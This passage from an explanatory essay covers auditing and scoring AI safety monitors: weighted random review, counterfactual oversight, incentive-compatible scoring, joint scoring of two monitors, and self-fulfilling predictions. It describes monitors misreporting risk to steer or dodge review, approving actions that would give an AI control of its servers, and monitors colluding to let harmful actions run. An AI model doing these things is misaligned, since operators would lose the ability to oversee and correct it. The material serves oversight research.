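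e × (L/e) + (1 − e) × 0 = L.

The average over all cases is therefore right in expectation, even though most cases have no label. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting, and it works for both training and testing.

Suppose that staff review all 80 blocked actions, 50 of the 420 with a report of 0.05 and 148 of the 9,500 with a report of 0.002. Each reviewed action represents all those in its group, so its weight is the size of the group divided by the number of reviews:

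| Report | Reviews | Weight | Harmful actions found, on average | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 148 | 64.2 | 0.3 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 8.4 | 2.5 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

Of the reviewed actions, 23% are harmful, so using that figure without weights would greatly overstate the agent's danger. The weighted counts add up to 100 harmful actions in 10,000, which matches the true rate of 1%.

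For blocked actions, developers have to decide what counts as a review. Corbin and colleagues, who study alerts that advise doctors against ordering a test, propose withholding a random share of the alerts so that some of the tests go ahead. If 5% are withheld, each result from those tests counts 20 times. They exclude results from tests that a doctor ordered despite seeing the alert, because the doctor may have known something that isn't in the records.

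If an operator applied this method to the 80 blocked actions, 4 would run each day and 3 of them would be harmful. Having a person read the blocked actions is much safer. A dangerous command is often recognizable from its text, whereas a bail judge can't tell by reading whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. The reviewer's label is still a judgment about what would have happened, and it may be wrong where the harm depends on details of the system that the reviewer can't see.

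### What an audit costs

Suppose an operator reviews a random 2% of the 9,920 allowed actions, or about 198 a day. The operator will find 0.8 harmful actions a day on average, and none on about 45% of days. If the operator instead reviews 50 actions from the 0.05 group, they will find 2.5 harmful ones on average.

The two kinds of audit serve different purposes. If the operator spent all 198 reviews on the 0.05 group, they would find about 10 harmful actions a day, but nobody would look at the 9,500 actions in the 0.002 group, which contain 19 of the 40 misses. If the monitor got worse at recognizing some kind of attack and began to report 0.002 for it, this audit would not reveal the change.

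Dividing the reviews between the groups is a good compromise. The table compares three ways to use 198 reviews. The last column gives the standard deviation of one day's estimate of the number of misses, whose true value is 40:

| Reviews in the 0.002 group | Reviews in the 0.05 group | Harmful actions found per day | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 8 | 0.8 | 44 |
| 148 | 50 | 2.8 | 37 |
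| 0 | 198 | 9.9 | no estimate for the 0.002 group |

The second plan finds more than three times as many harmful actions as the first, but its estimate is only slightly more precise. Most of the remaining error comes from the 0.002 group, where finding one harmful action adds 64 to the estimate. Averaging over 30 days reduces the typical error from 37 to about 7.

Checking whether the 0.002 report is accurate takes about as long. In 30 days, the second plan produces 4,440 reviews in that group. Reviewers should find about 9 harmful actions if the report is right and 18 if the true risk is twice as high. A difference that large would usually be noticeable despite random variation, but a smaller error could go unnoticed for months.

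Large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. At the 1% rate of false labels assumed earlier, the 148 daily reviews in the 0.002 group produce about 1.5 false labels. After weighting, these become 95 apparent harmful actions, compared with 19 real ones. A second person should therefore check every action in this group that a reviewer labels harmful. This adds fewer than two reviews a day, so it is probably the improvement that takes the least work.

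Weighted estimates become less precise as audits become rarer. Corbin and colleagues found that their corrected AUROC was right on average at every rate of withheld alerts from 99% down to 1%, but varied more between runs as the rate fell.

### Cases that have no chance of review

Inverse weighting fails if some kinds of case have no chance of review, because no weight can make up for a group with no labels. Statisticians use the term *positivity* for the requirement that every case have some chance of review. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that selective labels often violate it. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants would have to extrapolate from different cases to make a prediction about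 an ineligible defendant.

Threshold-based decisions are especially likely to violate positivity. If a monitor sends a reviewer every action it scores above 0.5 and no others, the remaining actions have no chance of being labeled. Chang and Wiens point out that medical testing often follows similarly sharp rules, which leave gaps in the data and make weighting unreliable.

Wang and colleagues show that adding randomness to a gate doesn't necessarily help. The amount of randomness in their gate's selection is adjustable, but it applies only to tasks above the threshold, so tasks below it are never selected. Sometimes selecting from the whole pool regardless of score would fix this, as would auditing rejected tasks at a known rate.

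They add that this audit rate should be fixed independently of the predictor's scores. The weighting formula doesn't require this, since auditing the 0.05 group more heavily still gives unbiased results as long as every audit probability is known and above zero. But a fixed minimum rate ensures that no report, however low, can rule out review of an action. It is not yet known how high the minimum must be when the predictor and its tasks keep changing, and Wang and colleagues consider this the part of their framework most in need of theory.

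De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a way to fill the gaps without new labels. They treat the experts' decision as the correct label in cases where experts almost always make the same decision. They tried this on reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In a test with partly simulated labels, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on reports that workers would confidently have dismissed. Adding the workers' decisions as labels corrected this.

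The method assumes that consistent experts are right, which is risky when the expert is an AI monitor. A monitor that blocks every command of a certain type is consistent, and treating its blocks as correct labels would confirm any mistakes it makes. The method makes more sense if the decisions come from experienced people who judged the cases independently of the monitor.

### Comparing decision-makers instead of auditing them

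When random audits are impossible, differences between decision-makers can provide some of the missing evidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, whose outcomes are known. The model picks the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers then compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to return with the stricter judge's results.

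*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows how much such comparisons can establish when cases are assigned at random. The data determine the true error rate exactly only under an assumption that the researchers consider too strong for most uses. Without it, the data give only a range for the error rate.

Comparing two monitors in live use is easier. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues on randomized trials of two decision systems, which applies here if harm from allowed actions comes to light. Suppose that an operator randomly assigns 10,000 actions to each of two monitors and later records these outcomes:

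| | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 40 | 9,880 |
| Second monitor | 30 | 9,870 |

Random assignment gives both monitors the same mix of actions, apart from chance, so the second monitor must have blocked 10 more harmful actions and 10 more harmless ones than the first. The operator learns this without inspecting any blocked actions, though the trial doesn't show how many harmless actions either monitor blocked in total.

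The method is much weaker for a monitor that has never been in live use. If a new monitor would allow 30 of the 80 actions that the current one blocked and discarded, anywhere from 0 to 30 of those might be harmful. D'Amour notes that combining data from two live systems can narrow such a range, but can't reduce it to a single number without further assumptions.

### Counterfactual oversight

Random audits can also give a monitor a reason to perform equally well on reviewed and unreviewed cases. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this counterfactual oversight, and describes it in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on the website Arbital. Applied to a monitor, it works as follows:

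1. The monitor reports on an action, and the system allows or blocks it.
2. A random draw then decides whether anyone will review the action, for example with a chance of 2%.
3. If the draw selects the action, a person reviews it, taking as much time as necessary.
4. The resulting label determines the monitor's score, and training updates the monitor.
5. If the draw does not select the action, nobody reviews it and the monitor's report stands.

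The monitor does best by predicting, for every action, what the reviewer would conclude if that action were drawn for review. That review never happens for 98% of the actions, which explains the word "counterfactual".

The order of the steps matters. When the monitor reports, nothing about the action can reveal whether it will be in the audit, because the draw hasn't happened yet. Reviewed and unreviewed actions therefore come from the same distribution:

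Pr(action, report | reviewed) = Pr(action, report | not reviewed).

If reviewed actions are a random sample and 1% of the reports on them are badly wrong, then the rate for unreviewed actions is also 1%, apart from sampling error. A monitor could do worse on unreviewed actions only by predicting which actions will be reviewed.

Tests on prepared examples aren't guaranteed to match the monitor's real work, and they can miss self-attribution bias, the tendency of a monitor to judge its own work more leniently. A random audit would include the monitor's own patches in the same proportion as its real work does.

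Christiano presents the idea as a stricter version of the existing good practice of continuing to label new data after release and trying to make it resemble the cases the system will face. He expects something less demanding will usually be enough. The strict version is valuable because it shows that the problems of changing conditions and misleading patterns in the training data can be solved with fairly little effort, even for very capable systems.

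### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on an unpredictable draw. Reviewing every fiftieth action is also a 2% audit, but a monitor that can count its actions could predict which ones will be reviewed. Reviewing only actions from office hours would be just as easy to exploit. The draw should happen after the report, on a system that the monitor can't read or influence.

If reviewers check actions with higher reports more often, the monitor can change an action's chance of review by changing the report. Reviewed and unreviewed actions then have the same distribution only among actions with similar reports. Unless the reviewed actions are weighted correctly, scoring may also reward the monitor for reports that avoid review.

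The labels must also be correct. Random audits ensure that a monitor predicts its reviewers' judgments equally well across all outputs, including those the reviewers get wrong. Extra audits therefore give a monitor no reason to report a fault it expects reviewers to miss. Spending more time on each review may help, and an operator can be thorough because only a few cases need review.

Finally, the operator must be able to tolerate the harm that occurs before the audit finds a mistake. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano considers a system that receives feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. Even if it learns from a single correction, it will make about 100 bad decisions before it gets one. If it needs ten corrections, it will make about 1,000. In general, the expected number is

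corrections needed ÷ chance of review.

With a 2% audit, it takes 50 bad decisions on average to get one correction, and there is a 13% chance that it takes more than 100. The corrections also only help while training continues. If developers train a monitor for a month and then release a frozen version, it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

Christiano defines the tolerable-harm condition more precisely in *Low-stakes alignment*. Let ρ be the most damage that one decision can do, k the number of decisions made before new data can change the system, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to at most a constant times

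ρk√T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision approaches zero over time. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and retraining takes three days, k is 30,000. That may be acceptable if the worst action wastes an hour of someone's work, but not if one action can destroy a company's backups.

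Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for simple (convex) learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano argues only that something similar is likely to hold. He also warns that a system can be unsafe even when each decision has small stakes, because a situation can get worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Random audits wouldn't reveal this if reviewers judged each step to be harmless.

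### Rare catastrophes

The guarantee is weakest for catastrophes, which Christiano defines in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) as events so bad that we aren't willing to let them happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Even reliable feedback can't prevent the harm if it comes after the event.

Audits are also unlikely to give advance warning. Suppose the monitor allows one catastrophic action in a million, which for this agent means one every 100 days. A 2% audit would select one such action about every 14 years, after roughly 50 had run. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million random reviews with no catastrophic action among them, or 41 years at 198 reviews a day.

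A mistake may affect only a few cases and still ruin the result. Christiano illustrates this with a system that must determine whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, a program gets the system's answer for each half of the range, tests whether the answers are consistent, and picks one half at random to split again. It continues until it reaches a single number, which a person checks. Suppose the system's only mistake is to treat 1 as prime. Its answers are all consistent and the final answer is wrong, but the check has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the number 1.

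A monitor can be dangerous without predicting which actions will be audited. Suppose it reports honestly on ordinary actions but approves any action that would give an AI system control of its own servers. It can recognize such actions from their content. The audit's guarantee still holds, because the monitor does equally badly on reviewed and unreviewed actions of this kind. But the audit may not include any such action until one has already succeeded.

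Christiano proposes searching for these failures before they happen. An adversary, which may be another AI system, invents situations in which the system under test might cause a catastrophe. A judge examines what the system does in each one, and every catastrophic response becomes a training example with a reward of −1. The search repeats until the adversary can no longer find a failure. The judge has to be more capable than the system, since a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person.

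Unlike a random audit, this kind of search can concentrate on the rarest and most dangerous cases, but those cases are artificial. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that an intelligent system may avoid acting catastrophically when it suspects it is in training. Attackers may also search harder than the developers did, and the search can take too much computation when failures are extremely rare. The operator can instead require review before any action that could do irreversible damage. This is practical only if such actions are few and the operator can identify them without relying on the monitor's report.

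## Monitors whose report decides the action: how scoring can reward false reports

Missing labels make a monitor hard to evaluate, and they can also give it an incentive to report falsely. When a high report stops an action, the report determines both what happens and whether it is ever scored. A scoring rule that is strictly proper for weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather, may not be proper for such a monitor.

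### Two scores that reward false reports

In the running example, the system blocks every action with a report above 0.5. Suppose that harm from executed actions is always discovered and that the system discards blocked actions. The developer trains the monitor by reinforcement learning on its Brier score. The monitor receives the negative squared error, −(p − Y)², for an executed action and 0 for a blocked one, because blocked actions have no label.

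Suppose an action has a true risk of 0.05. If the monitor reports 0.05, the action runs and the expected score is −0.05 × 0.95 = −0.0475. If it reports 0.51 instead, the system blocks the action and the score is 0. Every action with an uncertain outcome has a negative expected score if it runs, so the monitor does best by blocking all of them. On an ordinary day, it would stop 9,900 harmless actions along with the 100 harmful ones.

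The developer might respond by adding 1 to the score of every executed action, which creates the opposite problem. If an action has a true risk of 0.75 and the monitor reports it honestly, the system blocks the action and the monitor scores 0. If the monitor reports 0.5, the action runs, and the squared error is 0.25 whether or not harm follows, so the monitor scores 0.75. The monitor does best by reporting 0.5 for every dangerous action, and all 100 harmful actions run.

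| True risk | Report | Result | Score: minus squared error | Score: 1 minus squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 (honest) | runs | −0.0475 | 0.9525 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | blocked | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 (honest) | blocked | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | runs | −0.25 | 0.75 |

A bonus of 0.25 for executed actions leads to the right decisions. An honest report q below 0.5 scores 0.25 − q(1 − q) = (0.5 − q)² on average, which is more than the score of 0 for blocking the action. For a dangerous action, the best false report is 0.5, which scores 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the monitor gains nothing over blocking it.

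But this bonus doesn't make reports on blocked actions honest. Every report above 0.5 earns 0, so the monitor gains nothing by distinguishing a risk of 0.55 from one of 0.99. The right bonus also depends on the threshold. For a threshold t of 0.5 or less, it should be t(1 − t), so an operator who lowers the threshold to 0.1 has to change the bonus to 0.09. For a threshold above 0.5, no constant bonus works with squared-error scoring.

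These incentives matter only if a report's effect on the decision can influence training. It can in reinforcement learning, but not directly in ordinary supervised training on stored cases, because the reports can't change which cases are in the data. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the problem could still appear. A model might search for the report with the highest expected score, developers might keep whichever versions of a model score best, or a model trained on historical data might start to influence decisions once it is in use.

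### How models respond to the incentive

Language models distort their reports when they know a high report will be rewarded. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six agents that each offered material in answer to a query and stated the probability that the material was relevant. A coordinator selected the two agents with the highest confidence. The researchers kept the material and the initial confidence fixed, then asked the agents to report their confidence again under different payoffs.

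Rewarding agents for being selected raised their average confidence by 0.22 compared with a neutral request, and 96% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a Brier score to the reward reduced the increase to 0.07, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

The Brier score can't remove this incentive because a small lie costs very little and crossing the cutoff brings the whole benefit at once. If selection is worth b and the Brier score has weight η, an agent gains by overstating its confidence by d whenever

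b > ηd².

With b = 0.01 and η = 1, any agent less than 0.1 short of the cutoff gains by lying. A larger η narrows this range but never eliminates it. A monitor that stands to gain from a decision has the same incentive to lie whenever its honest report is close to the threshold.

Models respond much less to an incentive when they have to work it out for themselves. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models how much each part of a prompt had influenced their answer. They checked some of these reports by changing one part at a time and seeing whether the answer changed. When they checked mainly the parts that a model had called important, the model risked being penalized for noise in the check each time it called a part important.

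A simulated agent that maximized its score therefore reported zero influence for 37% of the parts. When the agent got a bonus for every claimed influence that was checked, it instead claimed influence for parts that had none. These are the two failures in the table above. Five real language models almost always chose the highest-scoring report when the prompt listed the scores, but did so much less often when the prompt only described the checking rule. This is only limited reassurance about training, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a rule it never worked out.

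### Reviewing a random share of blocked actions

To make the score proper again, the developer has to make blocked actions count as much as executed ones. Suppose staff review a random 5% of blocked actions, and the developer multiplies the score of each reviewed action by 20. The rest still score 0. This is the inverse weighting from the previous section, used here to correct the incentive. The weight cancels the chance of review, so a blocked action has the same expected score as an executed one, −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), and the monitor can't gain by changing the decision. For the action with a true risk of 0.05, a report of 0.51 now scores −0.26 on average, compared with −0.0475 for an honest report. For the action with a true risk of 0.75, an honest report scores −0.19 on average and a report of 0.5 scores −0.25. Adding 1 to every score before the weighting changes none of these comparisons.

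Reviewing 5% of blocked actions without multiplying their scores would not be enough. A report of 0.51 on the action with a 0.05 risk would have an expected penalty of only 0.013, still less than the 0.0475 for an honest report. Limiting extreme rewards, a common way to stabilize training, can cause the same problem. If no single penalty can exceed 1, the expected penalty for a blocked action is at most 0.05. The monitor would then do better to block an action with a 10% risk than to report the risk honestly, which has an expected penalty of 0.09.

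Unweighted checks can be enough in other settings. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, about 98% of reports became truthful when 10% of the checks went to parts chosen regardless of the report. Hiding a real influence lowered the score substantially if a check revealed it, while honest reports lost only a little to noise. Their proof compares honesty only with reporting zero for everything, so the evidence that honesty also scores better than partial distortion comes from the simulations.

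The weighting makes the scores much noisier. If staff reviewed every blocked action, an honest report of 0.75 would receive a penalty of 0.06 or 0.56. If they reviewed only 5%, the penalty would be 0 for 95% of blocked actions and either 1.25 or 11.25 for the rest. The average is still 0.19, but the variance is 34 times as large, so the monitor needs many more examples to learn the same thing. With 10% audits, Zhou and colleagues found that the variance was 15 times that of full auditing in one test setting and 30 times in the other.

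With 80 blocked actions a day, staff could review all of them and avoid weights. Random review becomes useful when there are too many blocks to read. If staff review 80 actions no matter how many the monitor blocks, each one's chance of review falls as the number of blocks rises. The developer then has to increase the weight to match. Otherwise, the monitor could lower its expected penalty per block by blocking more.

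### Why every option needs a chance of being scored

Researchers first studied this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the consequences of each option and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one. The experts are paid for accuracy, but only the chosen option produces an outcome to score.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays experts for improving the forecast of the chosen option.

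If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert is paid 0 because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar and the expert earns 2/9 on average. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5. A developer who rewarded a second monitor for correcting the first could create the same incentive, because the second monitor would get no reward for corrections about actions that were never taken.

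Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can fully solve this problem if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Hudson explains that if a score treats all actions and outcomes alike, it can't even guarantee that the best option is chosen. In one of Othman and Sandholm's examples, the first option succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. Under a logarithmic score, an honest expert gets ln 0.5, or −0.69, on average. If the expert instead claims that the first option succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker chooses the second, and the expert scores −0.56 on average because the second option's outcome is easier to predict.

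The bonus of 0.25 avoids this result because it treats running and blocking differently. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study scores that reward an expert for honestly reporting both the best action and the prediction for that action. Chen and colleagues describe a simple way to get a good recommendation, which is to offer the expert a share of the profit. But an expert rewarded in either of these ways has little reason to forecast accurately for options the decision maker rejects.

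Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that, to get honest forecasts about every option in a decision market, the decision maker must give each option some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, the expert's payment can't depend on what would have happened under that option. Two experts who disagree only about that option would then have the same best report, which can't be honest for both.

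If every option does have a chance, the decision maker can take any strictly proper score s and pay

s ÷ (chance that the option was chosen).

Dividing by the chance of being chosen cancels that chance, just as multiplying by 20 cancels a 5% chance of review. The payments become very large when the chance is small. An option with a 1 in 1,000 chance has its score multiplied by 1,000. The random choice is also hard to make credible, because a manager who has learned that one developer is slower than another must still be willing to hire the slower one.

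### Reviewing an action instead of running it

For a monitor, random choice would mean letting some actions run even though the monitor rated them dangerous. But the proof depends on whether an option can be scored, and an option can be scored without being taken. Staff can often judge a blocked command from its text, as noted earlier, or run it in an isolated copy of the system. The operator can therefore block every action above the threshold and use randomness only to choose which ones to review.

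*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) similarly proposes scoring experts against a proxy for the outcome, so the decision maker doesn't have to choose at random.

The incentive to report honestly then depends on the proxy's accuracy. Suppose that reviewers know which actions the system blocked and label 97% of them as harmful, regardless of whether they were. If the monitor reports 0.97 on an action with a true risk of 0.05, its expected penalty is 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.03. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.0475, so the monitor again gets a lower penalty by having the action blocked, even though the weights are correct. Reviewers should therefore see blocked and allowed actions in a random order, without the monitor's reports or decisions.

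### When approval has a value of its own

Weighted review corrects the incentive that comes from missing scores, but a monitor may have another reason to prefer one decision. For example, a developer might reward an agent for finishing tasks and also ask it to judge the risk of its own commands. The agent would then benefit from having its commands approved, even if every report received a correct score.

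*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) adds compensation to the score so that the expert no longer gains from influencing the decision. Zhou and colleagues tested this by subtracting the value of selection from their agents' payments, and gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each report. With the Brier score but no compensation, 75% crossed the cutoff. Compensation reduced this to 2%, and also charging agents for displacing others reduced it to 1%.

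The compensation has to be accurate. In simulations where the estimated value of selection was off by 5%, the coordinator made the same choices as with honest reports only about 15% of the time. With the extra charge, this rose to 47%.

An operator can instead expect some false reports and move the threshold. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyze an agent that receives a proper score for its report and also values approval. Let γ be the value of approval and β the weight of the Brier score. Reporting r when the true risk is q costs β(r − q)², so a lie that gains approval is worthwhile only if

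(r − q)² < γ/β.

If γ/β is 0.0025, the agent will understate a risk by up to 0.05 to gain approval. An operator who wants to allow risks of up to 0.10 should therefore approve only reports of 0.05 or less. Actions then fall into three groups:

| True risk | Report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.05 | honest | approved |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 | approved |
| above 0.10 | honest | blocked |

Every decision is correct, although the reports in the middle group are false. Here the method works only if γ/β is at most 0.01, because a larger misstatement would require a report below zero. The method also needs a score for every report, including those on blocked actions. Both remedies require the operator to know how much approval is worth to the monitor, which is much harder to determine for a trained model than for an expert with a contract.

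### Scoring two monitors against each other

Hudson proposes a way to remove the gain from steering a decision without trying the rejected options. Two predictors forecast the same outcomes, and each is paid for being more accurate than the other:

score of A = s(A's report, outcome) − s(B's report, outcome).

B's score uses the same formula with A and B swapped, so the two scores always add up to zero. If A steers the decision toward a more predictable option, both terms rise equally and A gains nothing. A can gain only by forecasting the chosen option better than B does.

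The decision maker also needs a suitable way to combine the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker believes the more favorable forecast for each option. For monitors, this means that an action runs if either one reports a risk of 0.5 or less. Suppose that both know the true risk and receive Brier scores, and that each gets 0 when the system blocks an action:

- **True risk 0.05:** If both monitors report 0.6, the system blocks the action. Either one could report 0.05 instead, get the action to run and beat the other by 0.55², or 0.30. Blocking a safe action is therefore not stable.
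- **True risk 0.75:** If both are honest, the system blocks the action and each gets 0. If one reports 0.5 to make the action run, it loses to the honest monitor by 0.25², or 0.06.

Hudson's proof generalizes these two cases. If one predictor makes a bad option look good enough to be chosen, the other can win by forecasting that option honestly. If one makes the best option look worse than it is, the other can win by forecasting it honestly, which gets it chosen. In equilibrium neither predictor can expect to gain, so the decision maker chooses the best option and both forecasts for it are honest.

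The forecasts for rejected options are less reliable. Both monitors could report 0.99 for the action with a 0.75 risk, and neither would gain by reporting 0.5 to make it run. Hudson shows that choosing partly at random can make these forecasts honest too. The random choice only has to include options the decision maker would be willing to take, so catastrophic options can be left out.

Believing the more favorable forecast is an awkward rule for safety, since most operators would want to block an action when either monitor raises an alarm. But under that cautious rule, both monitors could report 0.6 for every action and score 0 each time, because neither could make an action run on its own. Hudson proves that averaging two forecasts can also work, but averaging can fail when the blocking threshold is low. If one monitor reports 1, the average is at least 0.5 whatever the other reports, so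 the second monitor can't get a safe action through a threshold of 0.1. Choosing at random which monitor to believe avoids this problem.

Joint scoring is therefore most useful when nobody can review the rejected options, as with a choice between long-term plans. When staff can review blocked commands, ordinary scores with weighted review are simpler and reward each monitor for reporting honestly on every action.

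Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually chose the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson designed the training to reward the predictor for any effect its forecasts had on the choice.

With ordinary scoring, the predictor became very accurate about the actions that were chosen, partly by steering the decision maker toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, overall accuracy and the decision maker's results kept rising. Joint scoring also reduced manipulation by predictors that had already learned to manipulate. When the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model, joint scoring worked better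 than removing the reward for influencing the choice.

This is good evidence that the mechanism can work in training, but the setting was far simpler than monitoring. The predictors had no reason to cooperate, and no agent was trying to deceive them.

### Unequal knowledge, shared errors and collusion

Hudson's proof assumes that both predictors have the true probabilities. If one has better information than the other, it can again gain by steering the decision. Suppose an action's true risk is 0.60. Monitor A's estimate is correct, but monitor B's is 0.95, which B reports honestly. If A also reports honestly, the system blocks the action and A gets 0. If A reports 0.50 instead, the action runs. A's expected penalty is then 0.25 and B's is 0.36, so A's expected gain is 0.11, even though the operator wanted the action blocked.

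Even honest mistakes become more dangerous when the operator acts on the more favorable forecast. If each monitor independently has a 20% chance of reporting less than 0.5 for a harmful action, the chance that at least one does so is 36%, so the operator would let the action run more often with two monitors than with one.

Shared errors cause a different problem. If both monitors wrongly report 0.9 for a harmless type of command, the system blocks it every time and never gets a label that could correct them. If both report 0.02 for a disguised attack, the attack runs, and training on the resulting labels can still improve either monitor. But both monitors get a joint score of 0, the same as if they had been right, so the operator has to track their ordinary Brier scores to notice the mistake.

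Collusion is the most serious weakness when both monitors want the same harmful action to run. They could each report 0.01 for an action with a true risk of 0.75, and neither would lose anything, because their errors cancel. One could gain 0.55 by breaking the agreement and reporting honestly, but two copies of the same model might value the action more than the score. Hudson also considers predictors that coordinate, but only to raise their scores, so those results don't cover monitors that share an outside goal. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists preventing collusion between AI agents and monitoring systems as an open problem.

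Using monitors from different developers may make collusion harder. Scoring each monitor separately also penalizes a shared lie. If the operator reviews actions at random and the labels are correct, each monitor's penalty is 0.55 higher on average when it reports 0.01 instead of 0.75, however closely the two monitors agree.

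## Reports that change the outcome: the counterfactual oracle

Even a correct label can mislead when the report has changed the outcome. Unlike a rain forecast, which doesn't affect the rain, a warning to an engineer can affect whether a dangerous fault gets fixed.

### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

Hospitals already have this problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors who see a high probability give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure stays up and the prediction looks like a false alarm. The models that prompt the most effective treatment can therefore appear the least accurate.

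The same thing can happen to a monitor. Suppose it reports a 0.75 probability of an outage for each of 80 changes to a company's software, and 60 of them would cause an outage if nobody acted. Engineers read the warnings and fix 54 of the 60. Only 6 of the 80 changes then cause an outage, so a developer who recalibrates the monitor on these results lowers its report from 0.75 to 0.075. If the engineers stop responding to such low reports, the outages return. Random audits wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the developer already has a correct label for every change.

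*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that a model is useless for choosing treatments if it is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it. If 30% of the patients whose predicted risk is 0.30 have the outcome in both periods, using the model hasn't changed what happens to them. Likewise, if people prevent harm by acting on a monitor's warnings, the monitor should appear to overestimate risk.

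### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A prediction can also cause the outcome it describes. In a hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers a scarce form of life support only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get the treatment and dies. Retraining on such cases lowers the model's estimate for similar patients to zero, even if the treatment has improved enough to save some of them.

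This kind of harm can improve a model's results on ordinary accuracy checks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. Fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner. The survival gap between the two groups widens, so the model becomes better at telling them apart.

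People may also adapt to predictions that have no basis. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people faced the same choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI never updated its predictions, but participants changed their behavior in response to them, which changed how accurate the AI appeared. An arbitrary prediction could therefore come true and make the AI look skilled.

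### What a proper score rewards when reports have influence

Let f(p) be the probability of the outcome once people have read a report of p. A report is accurate only if

f(p) = p.

Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in 1954 that an accurate public prediction can exist even when people react to it, as Heitzig recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026).

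Suppose that attackers have a 90% chance of exploiting a security flaw if nobody warns the staff. The higher the reported risk, the harder the staff work on a fix, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The fixed point is 0.60. We calculated what three reports would lead to:

| Report | What is special about it | Actual chance of harm | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.575 | best expected score | 0.6125 | 0.239 |
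| 0.60 | accurate after people read it | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | the risk if nobody reads it | 0.45 | 0.450 |

A report that slightly understates the risk gets the best score. The staff work less hard when the reported risk is lower, so harm becomes more likely and therefore easier to predict. The report of 0.90 prevents the most harm but gets by far the worst score.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that for every strictly proper score, there are cases in which the only accurate report doesn't get the best expected score. If f varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring report is almost never accurate, apart from reports of complete certainty.

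This follows from the expected Brier penalty, which is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)). Starting from an accurate report, a small misstatement d adds a multiple of d² to the first term. But it also moves the true probability f(p), which changes the second term roughly in proportion to d. If d is small enough and makes the outcome more predictable, it lowers the second term by more than it raises the first.

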